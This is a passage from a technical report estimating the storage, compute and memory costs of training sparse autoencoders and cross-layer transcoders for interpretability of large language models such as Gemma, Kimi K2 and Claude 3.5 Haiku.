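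Lieberum and colleagues calculated that, for their project, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them once more. They needed each set repeatedly because they trained several dictionaries with different levels of sparsity at each location in the model, and they released more than 2,000 in total. Storage also let them retrain a dictionary when a setting worked poorly. They expected generating activations during training to be better when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or researchers know the exact training settings in advance. A small group that wants one dictionary for one layer could meet that last condition by copying published settings.

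Disk speed is a serious constraint because an autoencoder is simple and trains very quickly. Lieberum and colleagues report processing a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 activations a second, for a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips. Each activation takes up about 14 kilobytes, so the disks have to supply roughly 1.2 gibibytes a second for a single dictionary. The team reduced the load by having several training jobs share one server, which read each batch from disk once and passed it to all of them.

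The same figure shows a difficulty with generating activations during training. One of Goodfire's nodes produces 14,000 activations a second from Kimi K2 Thinking, so supplying 91,000 a second would take more than six nodes, or 52 GPUs. The comparison is rough, since Kimi's wider activations would slow the autoencoder down. Even so, for a very large model, much of the compute needed to make a dictionary can go to running the model rather than training the autoencoder.

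Stored activations also need shuffling. Neighbouring tokens come from the same text, and an autoencoder that saw them in order could learn false patterns from that order. Anthropic at first divided the shuffling among several jobs that each read the entire dataset, which eventually took days. It then switched to shuffling in passes. Each job reads a share of the data, shuffles it and distributes it across 100 files, so every pass makes the pieces 100 times smaller. On a machine that can hold 100 GB in memory, two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB, so Goodfire's 43 TB would need three.

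Lieberum and colleagues used a less demanding method, shuffling only within groups of about a million activations. They suspected a perfect shuffle would not improve the dictionaries much but did not test this systematically.

### Training repeatedly on fewer activations

The storage formula assumes that every training step uses a new activation. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tests whether an autoencoder can instead train several times on a smaller stored set.

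The experiments used activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B to train dictionaries of four sizes, from about 16,000 to 128,000 features. Each dictionary trained on a total of 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each combination of size and total, the number of distinct activations varied in eight steps, from every activation being new to a small set being used 128 times, which gave 96 training runs. The measure of quality was explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the dictionary reproduces.

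Very small sets gave poor results however often the autoencoder repeated them. With a total of 128 million, a 16,000-feature dictionary explained 58% of the variance when trained on 1 million distinct activations and 64% when every activation was new. As the stored set grew, however, quality soon levelled off. The table gives the smallest set that came within half a percentage point of the best result for a total of 1.28 billion:

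| Features in the dictionary | Distinct activations | Storage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 times |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would have taken 9.54 TiB. The saving depends on how much loss researchers accept. In the runs with a total of 640 million activations, lowering the permitted loss from half a percentage point to a quarter reduced the saving for the largest dictionary from eightfold to fourfold.

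Larger dictionaries need more distinct activations because repetition cannot teach an autoencoder a feature that is missing from the stored set. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a set of U activations contains no example is:

(1 − p)ᵁ

If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a set of 20 million tokens contains two examples on average and misses the feature about 14% of the time, while a set of 160 million contains 16 on average and almost never misses it. A small dictionary mostly has room for common features, so it loses little when rare ones are absent. A larger dictionary can use its extra features for rarer patterns, but only if the data contains enough examples of them. These estimates assume that tokens are independent, but a rare topic tends to fill one document and appear in no others, so they probably understate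 how much varied text is necessary.

Koriagin and colleagues also estimated how quickly repetition loses its value. They converted a repeated set into the number of new activations that would be equally useful:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct activations, R is the number of passes the autoencoder makes over them after the first, and R* measures how much repetition the dictionary tolerates. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is nearly as good as new data. When R is much larger, N_eff approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), so further repeats add almost nothing. In the fit, each doubling of the dictionary multiplied R* by about 0.69, so R* for the 128,000-feature dictionary was about a third of that for the 16,000-feature one.

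The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with two other types of autoencoder, and with mathematical text and Python code. In separate interpretability tests, scores changed little with the size of the stored set, but automated labelling needed sets two to four times larger than those chosen for explained variance to reach its best results.

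The results may not hold for frontier models, because Koriagin and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. They also trained each dictionary only once, so random variation could account for some of the small differences, and they didn't measure running time. In principle, repeating activations saves computation as well as storage, because the large model only has to process the text for the distinct activations. If an eightfold saving held for Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire's data would shrink from 43 TB to about 5 TB and collection time from 476 GPU-hours to about 60.

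Frontier models may also need much larger dictionaries than the study tested. The number of distinct activations required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, at about 1,200 per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16 million features, the size OpenAI used for GPT-4, would require around 20 billion distinct activations, or nearly 300 TB for a single layer at Kimi's width. This is only a rough estimate because that dictionary is more than a hundred times larger than any in the study, but it suggests that repetition won't keep storage small for researchers looking for a frontier model's rarer features.

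## The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder

Once researchers have activations, they train the sparse autoencoder on them. The compute this takes depends on the width of an activation (d), the number of features (n) and the number of training tokens (T). T includes repeats, because training on a stored activation again takes as much compute as training on a new one.

### Counting the operations

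Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. To score one feature, the encoder multiplies each of the activation's d numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2d operations. Scoring all n features takes 2dn. Ordinary training, which researchers call dense because it includes the zeros in every calculation, has six calculations of this size. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, list them:

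- The encoder's forward pass scores the features.
- The decoder's forward pass rebuilds the activation from them.
- The decoder gradient measures how each decoder weight should change.
- The latent gradient carries the error back from the rebuilt activation to the feature values.
- The encoder gradient measures how each encoder weight should change.
- The pre-bias gradient carries the error back through the encoder to the offset b.

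Together they take 12dn operations per token, so the whole training run takes:

C_train ≈ 12 × d × n × T

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives 10 instead of 12 for a plain linear autoencoder because it does not count the last item on the list.

Gemma Scope's training speed provides a rough check on the formula. For one batch of 4,096 activations of width 3,584 and a dictionary of 131,000 features, the formula gives 23 trillion operations. Each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight TPU chips, so each chip performed 64 trillion operations a second. Lieberum and colleagues report that this was 50.8% of the hardware's maximum, which implies a maximum of 126 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the 123 trillion that Google advertises.

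Someone also has to run the language model to produce the activations:

C_run ≈ 2 × P × T

A forward pass over T tokens takes about 2 × P × T operations, where P is the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses this standard approximation. It uses 6 × P × T for training, since the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. For mixtures of experts, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, counts only the parameters that are active for a token.

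Running the model and training the autoencoder take the same number of operations when n = P ÷ 6d, where n is the number of features in the dictionary, P is the model's active parameter count and d is its width. For Kimi K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters and a width of 7,168, that is about 760,000 features. Running the model takes more operations below that size, but training the autoencoder soon takes far more as the dictionary grows past it.

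### What sparse kernels save

Most of those 12dn operations involve zeros. With a dictionary of 16 million features and k set to 100, TopK leaves 100 values to decode, but a dense decoder still multiplies all the other columns by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that skip the zeros in the decoder's forward pass and in three of the gradients. For the pre-bias gradient, they summed the gradients across the whole batch and then multiplied the sum by the encoder weights once, instead of once per token.

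The encoder's forward pass stays dense, because finding the k largest scores requires computing all n. The compute needed therefore falls at best from 12 × d × n × T to 2 × d × n × T. Gao and colleagues describe this sixfold saving as a theoretical limit, and they report that the encoder's forward pass took up much of the compute in practice. They don't give a measured speed-up for the kernels alone. At the largest sizes, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs, but that comparison also includes their methods for dividing the work among GPUs.

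Memory is also a problem. OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments. At that size, a dictionary of 16 million features produces about 2 trillion scores per batch, which take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes each. OpenAI split its largest autoencoder into 512 parts. Each part yielded only its own highest scores, so the GPUs had to exchange results to find the k highest overall.

### A large dictionary for a trillion-parameter model

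Suppose researchers wanted to train a dictionary for a model of Kimi K2's shape, with 16 million features and 40 billion training tokens, like the one OpenAI trained for GPT-4. According to Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 61 layers and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. All the results below are calculated from the formulas.

Pretraining: 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

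Running the model over 40 billion tokens: 2 × 32.6 billion × 40 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹

Dense training, one layer: 12 × 7,168 × 16 million × 40 billion ≈ 5.5 × 10²²

Sparse kernels, one layer: 2 × 7,168 × 16 million × 40 billion ≈ 9.2 × 10²¹

One run of the model supplies the activations for every layer, so the full set needs 61 autoencoders but still only one run:

| Dictionaries for | Method | Operations, including the model run | Share of pretraining compute |
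|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Dense | 5.8 × 10²² | 1.9% |
| One layer | Sparse kernels | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| All 61 layers | Dense | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 111% |
| All 61 layers | Sparse kernels | 5.6 × 10²³ | 19% |

Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer takes little compute compared with pretraining the model. Training one on every layer with dense methods would take more compute than pretraining did, and even a full sixfold reduction would leave the total at nearly a fifth of pretraining compute. These figures assume one site per layer and one successful training run per autoencoder. Transcoders whose features write to several later layers would need still more compute.

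The comparison somewhat overstates the dictionaries' relative compute, because estimates based on active parameters are too low for mixture-of-experts models in practice. *Hugging Carbon* multiplies its estimates for these models by 1.5 to account for the overhead of routing tokens to experts. The same correction to Kimi K2's pretraining compute would lower the shares for all 61 layers to about 74% and 12%.

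Operation counts can also be a poor guide to time. At the speed Goodfire measured on Kimi K2 Thinking, running the model over 40 billion tokens would take about 6,300 GPU-hours. Training the dictionary with sparse kernels would take about 6,400 GPU-hours if each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, an assumed rate that is plausible for large, regular matrix multiplications on recent hardware. The times are nearly equal, even though training takes 3.5 times as many operations, because Goodfire's GPUs achieved only about 114 trillion useful operations a second when running the model.

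The dictionary's encoder and decoder would together have 229 billion parameters, seven times as many as Kimi K2 uses for a token. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes per number, the parameters and averages alone would take up 2.75 terabytes, which would require 20 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. A university group might manage the compute for one layer by training for longer, but it would still need all those GPUs at once, or a much slower system that stores some of the numbers outside GPU memory.

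### Why researchers want large dictionaries

The Qwen team fixed its language-mixing problem with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, so a dictionary can be useful without millions of features. The case for much larger dictionaries comes mainly from 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic trained SAEs on their own frontier models.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. With 32 active features per token, it reduces to roughly:

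error ≈ 1.5 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

An error of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation. With 131,000 features, the formula gives an error of 0.42, and with 16 million it gives 0.30. In the formula, adding features never brings the error below 0.20, possibly because activations contain noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. Halving the part of the error above 0.20 takes about 70 times as many features.

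For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder until it stopped improving grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token is proportional to n, so total compute grew as n^1.65, and ten times as many features took about 45 times as much compute. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-feature autoencoder until it stopped improving. Gao and colleagues expect the n^0.65 trend to fail eventually, because the number of tokens available to train each feature would shrink towards zero if it continued. The largest autoencoders would then need more compute than the trend predicts.

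Even a large dictionary can miss rare concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. According to Mudide and colleagues, the Anthropic team estimated that orders of magnitude more features probably remained to be found. For someone looking for evidence of a rare and dangerous behaviour, a missing feature matters more than a slightly higher average error.

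Many features in a dictionary can be dead, meaning they haven't been active in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary were alive. Dense training uses as much compute on a dead feature as on a live one, so by the end almost two-thirds of the compute in each training step went to features that contributed nothing. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of features died when the team took no precautions. Two changes reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary. The team started each feature's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights. It also added a second loss that trained dead features to reproduce what the live ones had missed, which took about 10% more compute.

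Even so, replacing GPT-4's activations with this dictionary's reconstructions reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which uses the damage from setting the activations to zero as its worst case. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model's predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Expressing the loss in terms of pretraining compute is more informative because it shows how much of the developer's investment the dictionary fails to reproduce.

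Neither measure shows whether a particular feature is useful, though, and the test changed only one layer. A dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations poorly may still be enough for a researcher studying a common concept.

Companies have since trained SAEs on much larger open-weight models, but they have published less about the compute required. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's account of its SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking does not give the number of features or the training compute. With only 3 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 131,000 features would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train densely, a sixth of what it takes to run the model on those tokens. OpenAI's 2024 figures therefore remain a better basis for estimating the compute needed to train a very large dictionary.

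### What real projects have spent

Small experiments are very cheap. The SAEBench team, which develops tests for SAEs, has described a run that costs about $1, including the cost of producing the activations. It trains six dictionaries of 16,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 200 million tokens.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports training 30 dictionaries of the same size on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 500 million tokens each. This took about 60 hours on two A800 GPUs, or four GPU-hours per dictionary. The same set took 37 hours for Qwen 2.5 3B and 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B. By the formulas, training all 30 dictionaries for the 9B model takes about as many operations as running that model over the text once, so sharing activations among dictionaries greatly reduces the total compute at this size.

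Evaluating sparse autoencoders can take as much compute as training them, or more. Wang and colleagues list six SAEBench evaluations that together took about 2.3 hours for each Gemma 2 9B dictionary on the same two GPUs, or 69 hours for all 30. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 dictionaries on language-model activations took about 84 hours on an H100 GPU, while evaluating them took 500 to 650 hours because the researchers tested each dictionary at many stages of its training. The paper estimates that the whole project used two to three times the compute of its listed runs combined.

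A single GPU is also enough for a somewhat larger dictionary on a somewhat larger model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs of 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 500 million activations and one H200 GPU for each. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used much more training text, 80 gigabytes, and one dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on A100s. A second dictionary, for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 352 GPU-hours with the same text and the same ratio of features to model width. The formula predicts fewer GPU-hours for the second dictionary, so differences in software or settings apparently tripled the total.

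The compute needed rises steeply when researchers want to cover a whole model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 14 H20 GPUs to train dictionaries at three places in the layers of Qwen3 models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope was far larger. Lieberum and colleagues report in their technical paper that it used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the accompanying announcement, they give the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned from.

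The percentages look different but describe nearly the same amount. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens:

20% of GPT-3: 0.20 × 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10²²

15% of Gemma 2 9B: 0.15 × 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

The paper's list of dictionaries gives a third estimate. Summing 12 × d × n × T over every combination of model, place and dictionary size gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Each dictionary was trained at roughly five sparsity levels on average, which brings the total to about 6 × 10²². The close agreement with the earlier estimates suggests that the formula works well for whole projects. About four-fifths of the compute went to repeating dictionaries at additional sparsity levels.

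At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, training Gemma Scope would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, nearly 400 times as many as the 30 dictionaries Wang and colleagues trained for the same 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues say the high cost of a comprehensive suite limits research outside industry, which is why they released theirs. Many academic groups can already afford to cover a single layer of a model with up to about 9 billion parameters, but complete coverage costs much more.

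### Cheaper designs

After sparse kernels have removed most of the other work, the encoder's forward pass is the obvious target. Mudide and colleagues divide the autoencoder into N smaller ones, called experts. A small router network looks at each activation and sends it to a single expert, which scores only its own n ÷ N features. They call this a Switch SAE. The encoder's cost falls to:

2 × d × (n ÷ N) × T

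The router adds very little compute. In the Kimi K2 example, using 64 experts would reduce the compute for scoring one layer's features from 9.2 × 10²¹ operations to about 1.4 × 10²⁰, or roughly an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the model. The dictionary would still have 229 billion parameters, so the memory problem would remain.

Mudide and colleagues found that a Switch SAE could often reach the same reconstruction error as a TopK autoencoder with about a tenth of the compute, but did worse with the same total number of features. An activation can contain any mixture of concepts, but it is sent to only one expert. If a legal term can occur in either Chinese or English text, and different experts process the two languages, both experts need a feature for the term. In the experiments, 5 to 10% of the features in the Switch SAEs were near-duplicates of others, compared with none in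 the TopK version.

They expect this disadvantage to become negligible at large sizes, because the gap narrowed as their dictionaries grew. They tested the design mainly on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a width of 768, and also on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The design worked less well on the outputs of MLPs and attention heads than on the residual stream, which would limit its use for dictionaries that cover every part of a layer.

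*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports that duplication is so common that a Switch SAE often performs only about as well as a standard TopK one. It proposes the Scale SAE, which sends each activation to two or more experts and keeps the highest scores across them. Concepts that occur together can then come from different experts. The encoder's compute rises in proportion to the number of active experts, so reducing duplication uses up part of the compute saved.

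Factorised designs replace the encoder's large matrix with smaller ones. In the simplest version, the encoder compresses the activation from d numbers to r, then uses those r numbers to score all n features. This takes about 2r(d + n) operations per token instead of 2dn. If r is an eighth of d and n is much larger than d, the encoder needs only slightly more than an eighth as many operations. But it may confuse features whose differences were lost in the compression.

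*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts the decoder so that each feature's direction can have non-zero values at only a few randomly chosen positions, and the encoder reuses the same weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the four models tested, each feature had 7 learned decoder values instead of about 2,000, a 293-fold reduction. The autoencoder kept 84% of the dense version's score for preserving the model's predictions.

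That score, like the 98.2% for GPT-4, is measured against a lenient baseline, the damage from setting the activation to zero. If a dictionary that scored 98.2% could still lose the equivalent of nine-tenths of GPT-4's pretraining compute, keeping only 84% of a dense dictionary's score may mean a serious loss. The two results come from very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The main experiments used the even smaller Pythia-70M and only 200,000 training tokens. Mendoza-Smith makes a good case that the design saves storage, but these tests provide little evidence about training a large dictionary for a frontier model.

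Researchers can also store numbers with fewer bits, which reduces memory use and can make multiplication faster. Goodfire compared eleven ways of doing this for a dictionary of 32,768 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Storing Adam's running averages in low precision made the autoencoder fail on rare, unusually large activations, such as those at the start of a text, rather than on typical ones. Changing how the optimizer rounded numbers recovered most of the lost performance. Averaging the error over ordinary text could have hidden this failure, so anyone using this method on a larger model would need to check unusual inputs separately.

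These savings look useful, but the largest model named in the tests has about 3 billion parameters. Until someone repeats the tests on a frontier-sized model, the dense and sparse-kernel figures are a safer guide to the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder on one.

### Whether the relative cost rises with model size

For dictionaries at every layer, the cost of dense training as a share of the model's pretraining compute is:

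(12 × d × n × T × L) ÷ (6 × P × D)

L is the number of layers and D is the number of pretraining tokens. A standard transformer has about 12d² parameters in each layer, so P is roughly 12 × d² × L, and the formula simplifies to:

share ≈ (n × T) ÷ (6 × d × D)

The number of layers cancels out, because a deeper model needs more dictionaries but also takes more compute to pretrain. For the Kimi K2 example, the shortcut gives 96%, reasonably close to the 111% from the full calculation.

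If researchers use the same number of features and tokens for every model, the compute needed to train the dictionaries falls relative to pretraining compute as models get wider and train on more text. Dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained densely on 8 billion tokens at every layer, would take compute equal to about 0.44% of Gemma 2 9B's pretraining compute and 0.18% of Kimi K2's. The relative compute is lower still for Kimi K3, which is as wide as Kimi K2 but has more active parameters (104 billion, according to the model description, *Kimi K3*). Training a 16-million-feature dictionary for one of its layers would take 6.6 times as many operations as running the model over the same text, compared with 21 times for Kimi K2.

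A fixed number of features probably describes a larger model less well than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With k held constant, the larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

The ratio of dictionary-training compute to pretraining compute therefore depends on how quickly the required number of features grows. Suppose that developers increase depth in proportion to width and pretraining tokens in proportion to parameters, and that dictionaries follow OpenAI's n^0.65 trend for training tokens. The ratio then stays constant if the number of features grows as about the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 6.4 times as many features. The ratio would rise if the larger model needed more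 features than that and fall if it needed fewer.

The published measurements do not establish which of these applies to frontier models. OpenAI's comparison is the most relevant, but it covered one family of models and measured only reconstruction error at a fixed k. To settle the question, researchers would need to train dictionaries on models of several sizes until each dictionary preserved its model's predictions equally well, then compare the compute used. They would also need to check that the dictionaries contained the rare features that justify their larger sizes.

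## Transcoders and how their cost grows with the number of layers

Researchers needed only one SAE to show that a Chinese-language feature became active just before a Qwen model switched languages. To find out what activated that feature, they have to trace the computation back through the earlier layers, which requires a dictionary at each of those layers.

### Why tracing a computation needs every layer

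Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a feature's score into contributions from the token's initial vector and from each earlier attention head and MLP. They might find that most of a layer 20 feature's score came from the MLP at layer 12. They would then know where to look, but the MLP's output is an unlabelled vector that explains little by itself.

An SAE trained on an MLP's output can identify the features in that output, but not which of the MLP's inputs produced them. The MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the others, and a link between two SAE features measured on one text may not hold on another. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, researchers can see which layer-12 features raised the score at layer 20, then trace the causes of those features back to the words of the prompt. They can't trace paths through the MLP of a layer that has no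 transcoder.

### What cross-layer transcoders cost

The simplest way to cover a model is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. But models often strengthen the same information over many layers, and per-layer transcoders then produce long chains of nearly identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes such a chain in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. When the model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed seven Copenhagen features in a row.

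The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to shorten these paths. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ z₁ + D₂,ℓ z₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ z_ℓ

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, z₁ holds the active features at layer 1, and D₁,ℓ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer ℓ. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the whole chain to features at layer 1.

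A feature at layer 1 of an L-layer model needs L decoder directions, a feature at layer 2 needs L − 1, and so on:

Per-layer transcoders: L decoders

Cross-layer transcoder: L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) ÷ 2 decoders

Both designs need L encoders. The last column of the table compares their total parameters, including encoders, for the same number of features:

| Model | Layers | Per-layer decoders | Cross-layer decoders | CLT parameters relative to per-layer |
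|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 26 | 351 | 7 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 42 | 903 | 11 times |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 61 | 1,891 | 16 times |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 93 | 4,371 | 24 times |

Dense training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the same rate as for an SAE. With activations of width d, m features per layer and T training tokens, a CLT therefore takes:

C_CLT ≈ 6 × d × m × T × [L + L(L + 1) ÷ 2]

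The formula's results are close to two estimates published by Ameisen and colleagues. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features in total and 1 billion tokens, they estimate 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁰. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 GPU-hours, and the formula gives 7.3 × 10²¹.

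For a model of Kimi K2's shape, training a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on 16 billion tokens would take about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, or 22% of the model's pretraining compute. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features would take about 4.1 × 10²², or 1.4%.

A CLT can still be worth the extra compute per feature because it needs fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders trained with the same compute, depending on the measure. Their published graph comparisons use the 18-layer model, where a cross-layer feature has about five times as many parameters as a per-layer one. At 61 layers it would have 16 times as many, so a CLT would have to reduce the number of features by much more to justify the extra compute.

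CLTs also put more load on the network between GPUs. The team divided the features among many GPUs, each of which computed a partial prediction, and the GPUs had to add these together. Because a CLT predicts every layer's output at once, each GPU sends about L times as much data as it would for a per-layer transcoder.

### Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 30 million features across all layers, and Ameisen and colleagues report training it on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

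The published compute estimates cover the Gemma models but not Haiku. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had six times as many features as the one in the Gemma 2 9B estimate and was trained on about 5.3 times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, training its CLT would have taken roughly 120,000 H100-hours. Haiku's actual dimensions are not public, so the real figure could be very different.

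Once they had a CLT, the researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt they wanted to explain. Each graph shows which features, prompt words and reconstruction errors led the model to a particular next token. As with ordinary transcoders, the strength of each link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight.

Attention and normalisation still introduce nonlinear steps between features at different layers. The researchers freeze these steps at the values the model computed for the prompt being studied, which makes the remaining connections linear. A feature's score is then the sum of all the links into it.

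Calculating the links takes a backward pass through the model for each target feature, so it requires access to gradients. On average, 235 features in the Haiku CLT were active on each token, so a 100-token prompt would have more than 23,000 active features. To save computation, the team sometimes started at the output and traced only the most influential features. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of links by a factor of 500, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People still have to read the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

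Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active. They then tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model output other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

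Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, and the team says even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

The largest Haiku CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the best 18-layer model CLT, which had only a third as many features. In an attribution graph, the part of each MLP output that the CLT fails to reconstruct appears as an error node. Adding these nodes makes the calculation reproduce the model's output exactly, so an exact match is not evidence that the features explain the answer. An error node has links to later features but none from earlier ones, so a path traced backward from the output stops when it reaches one.

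Sometimes errors hide almost the whole computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The text was very different from the CLT's training data. Safety researchers often need to examine unusual inputs like this one, so a good average reconstruction would not reassure them much.

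Better reconstruction alone would not explain attention. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer to features near the letter B. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year, because the researchers had frozen the attention patterns that carried this information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and added it to attribution graphs. The OpenMOSS group has also released tools for graphs that include attention, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

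Standard graphs also omit inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that become inactive when the model recognises a person or thing. To explain why a model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know what switched these features off.

A CLT can also predict the right MLP outputs through different steps from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT graph did not. If the model does use this reinforcement, the CLT graph's shorter explanation is wrong. When the team changed activations in the 18-layer model, the CLT's predicted effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real ones one layer later, and the match worsened in later layers. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening in the model.

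### What Gemma Scope 2 trained

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained transcoders at every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, with versions of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at each layer. The team trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B.

According to the technical paper, CLTs are hard to train at scale. The activations in each batch grow in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of parameters and the compute for dense training grow with the square of that number. The team made the growth in compute roughly linear by adapting the sparse kernels that Gao and colleagues developed for SAEs. The parameters still had to stay in memory because any feature might be active on the next token, so the team spread the decoder weights across many chips.

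To shorten training further, the team built each CLT from transcoders it had already trained. It went through the layers in order and chose features from each, skipping any that closely matched one it had already picked. Training began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number. According to the paper, multi-layer dictionaries still require much more compute than single-layer ones.

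The paper does not explain why the CLTs stop at 1B, but the growth in parameters is a likely reason. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, while the 27B model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With the same number of features per layer, a CLT for the 27B model would need 26 times as many decoder parameters as one for the 1B model.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels, which Anthropic did not use for its CLTs, could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. In the Kimi K2 example, a 30-fold reduction would lower the total from 22% to about 0.7% of pretraining compute. The CLT would still have 6.9 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model. Together with Adam's running averages, these parameters would take up about 83 terabytes at four bytes per number, enough to fill the memory of nearly 600 GPUs with 141 gigabytes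 each. With sparse kernels, memory would therefore be a more serious obstacle than arithmetic for very deep models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

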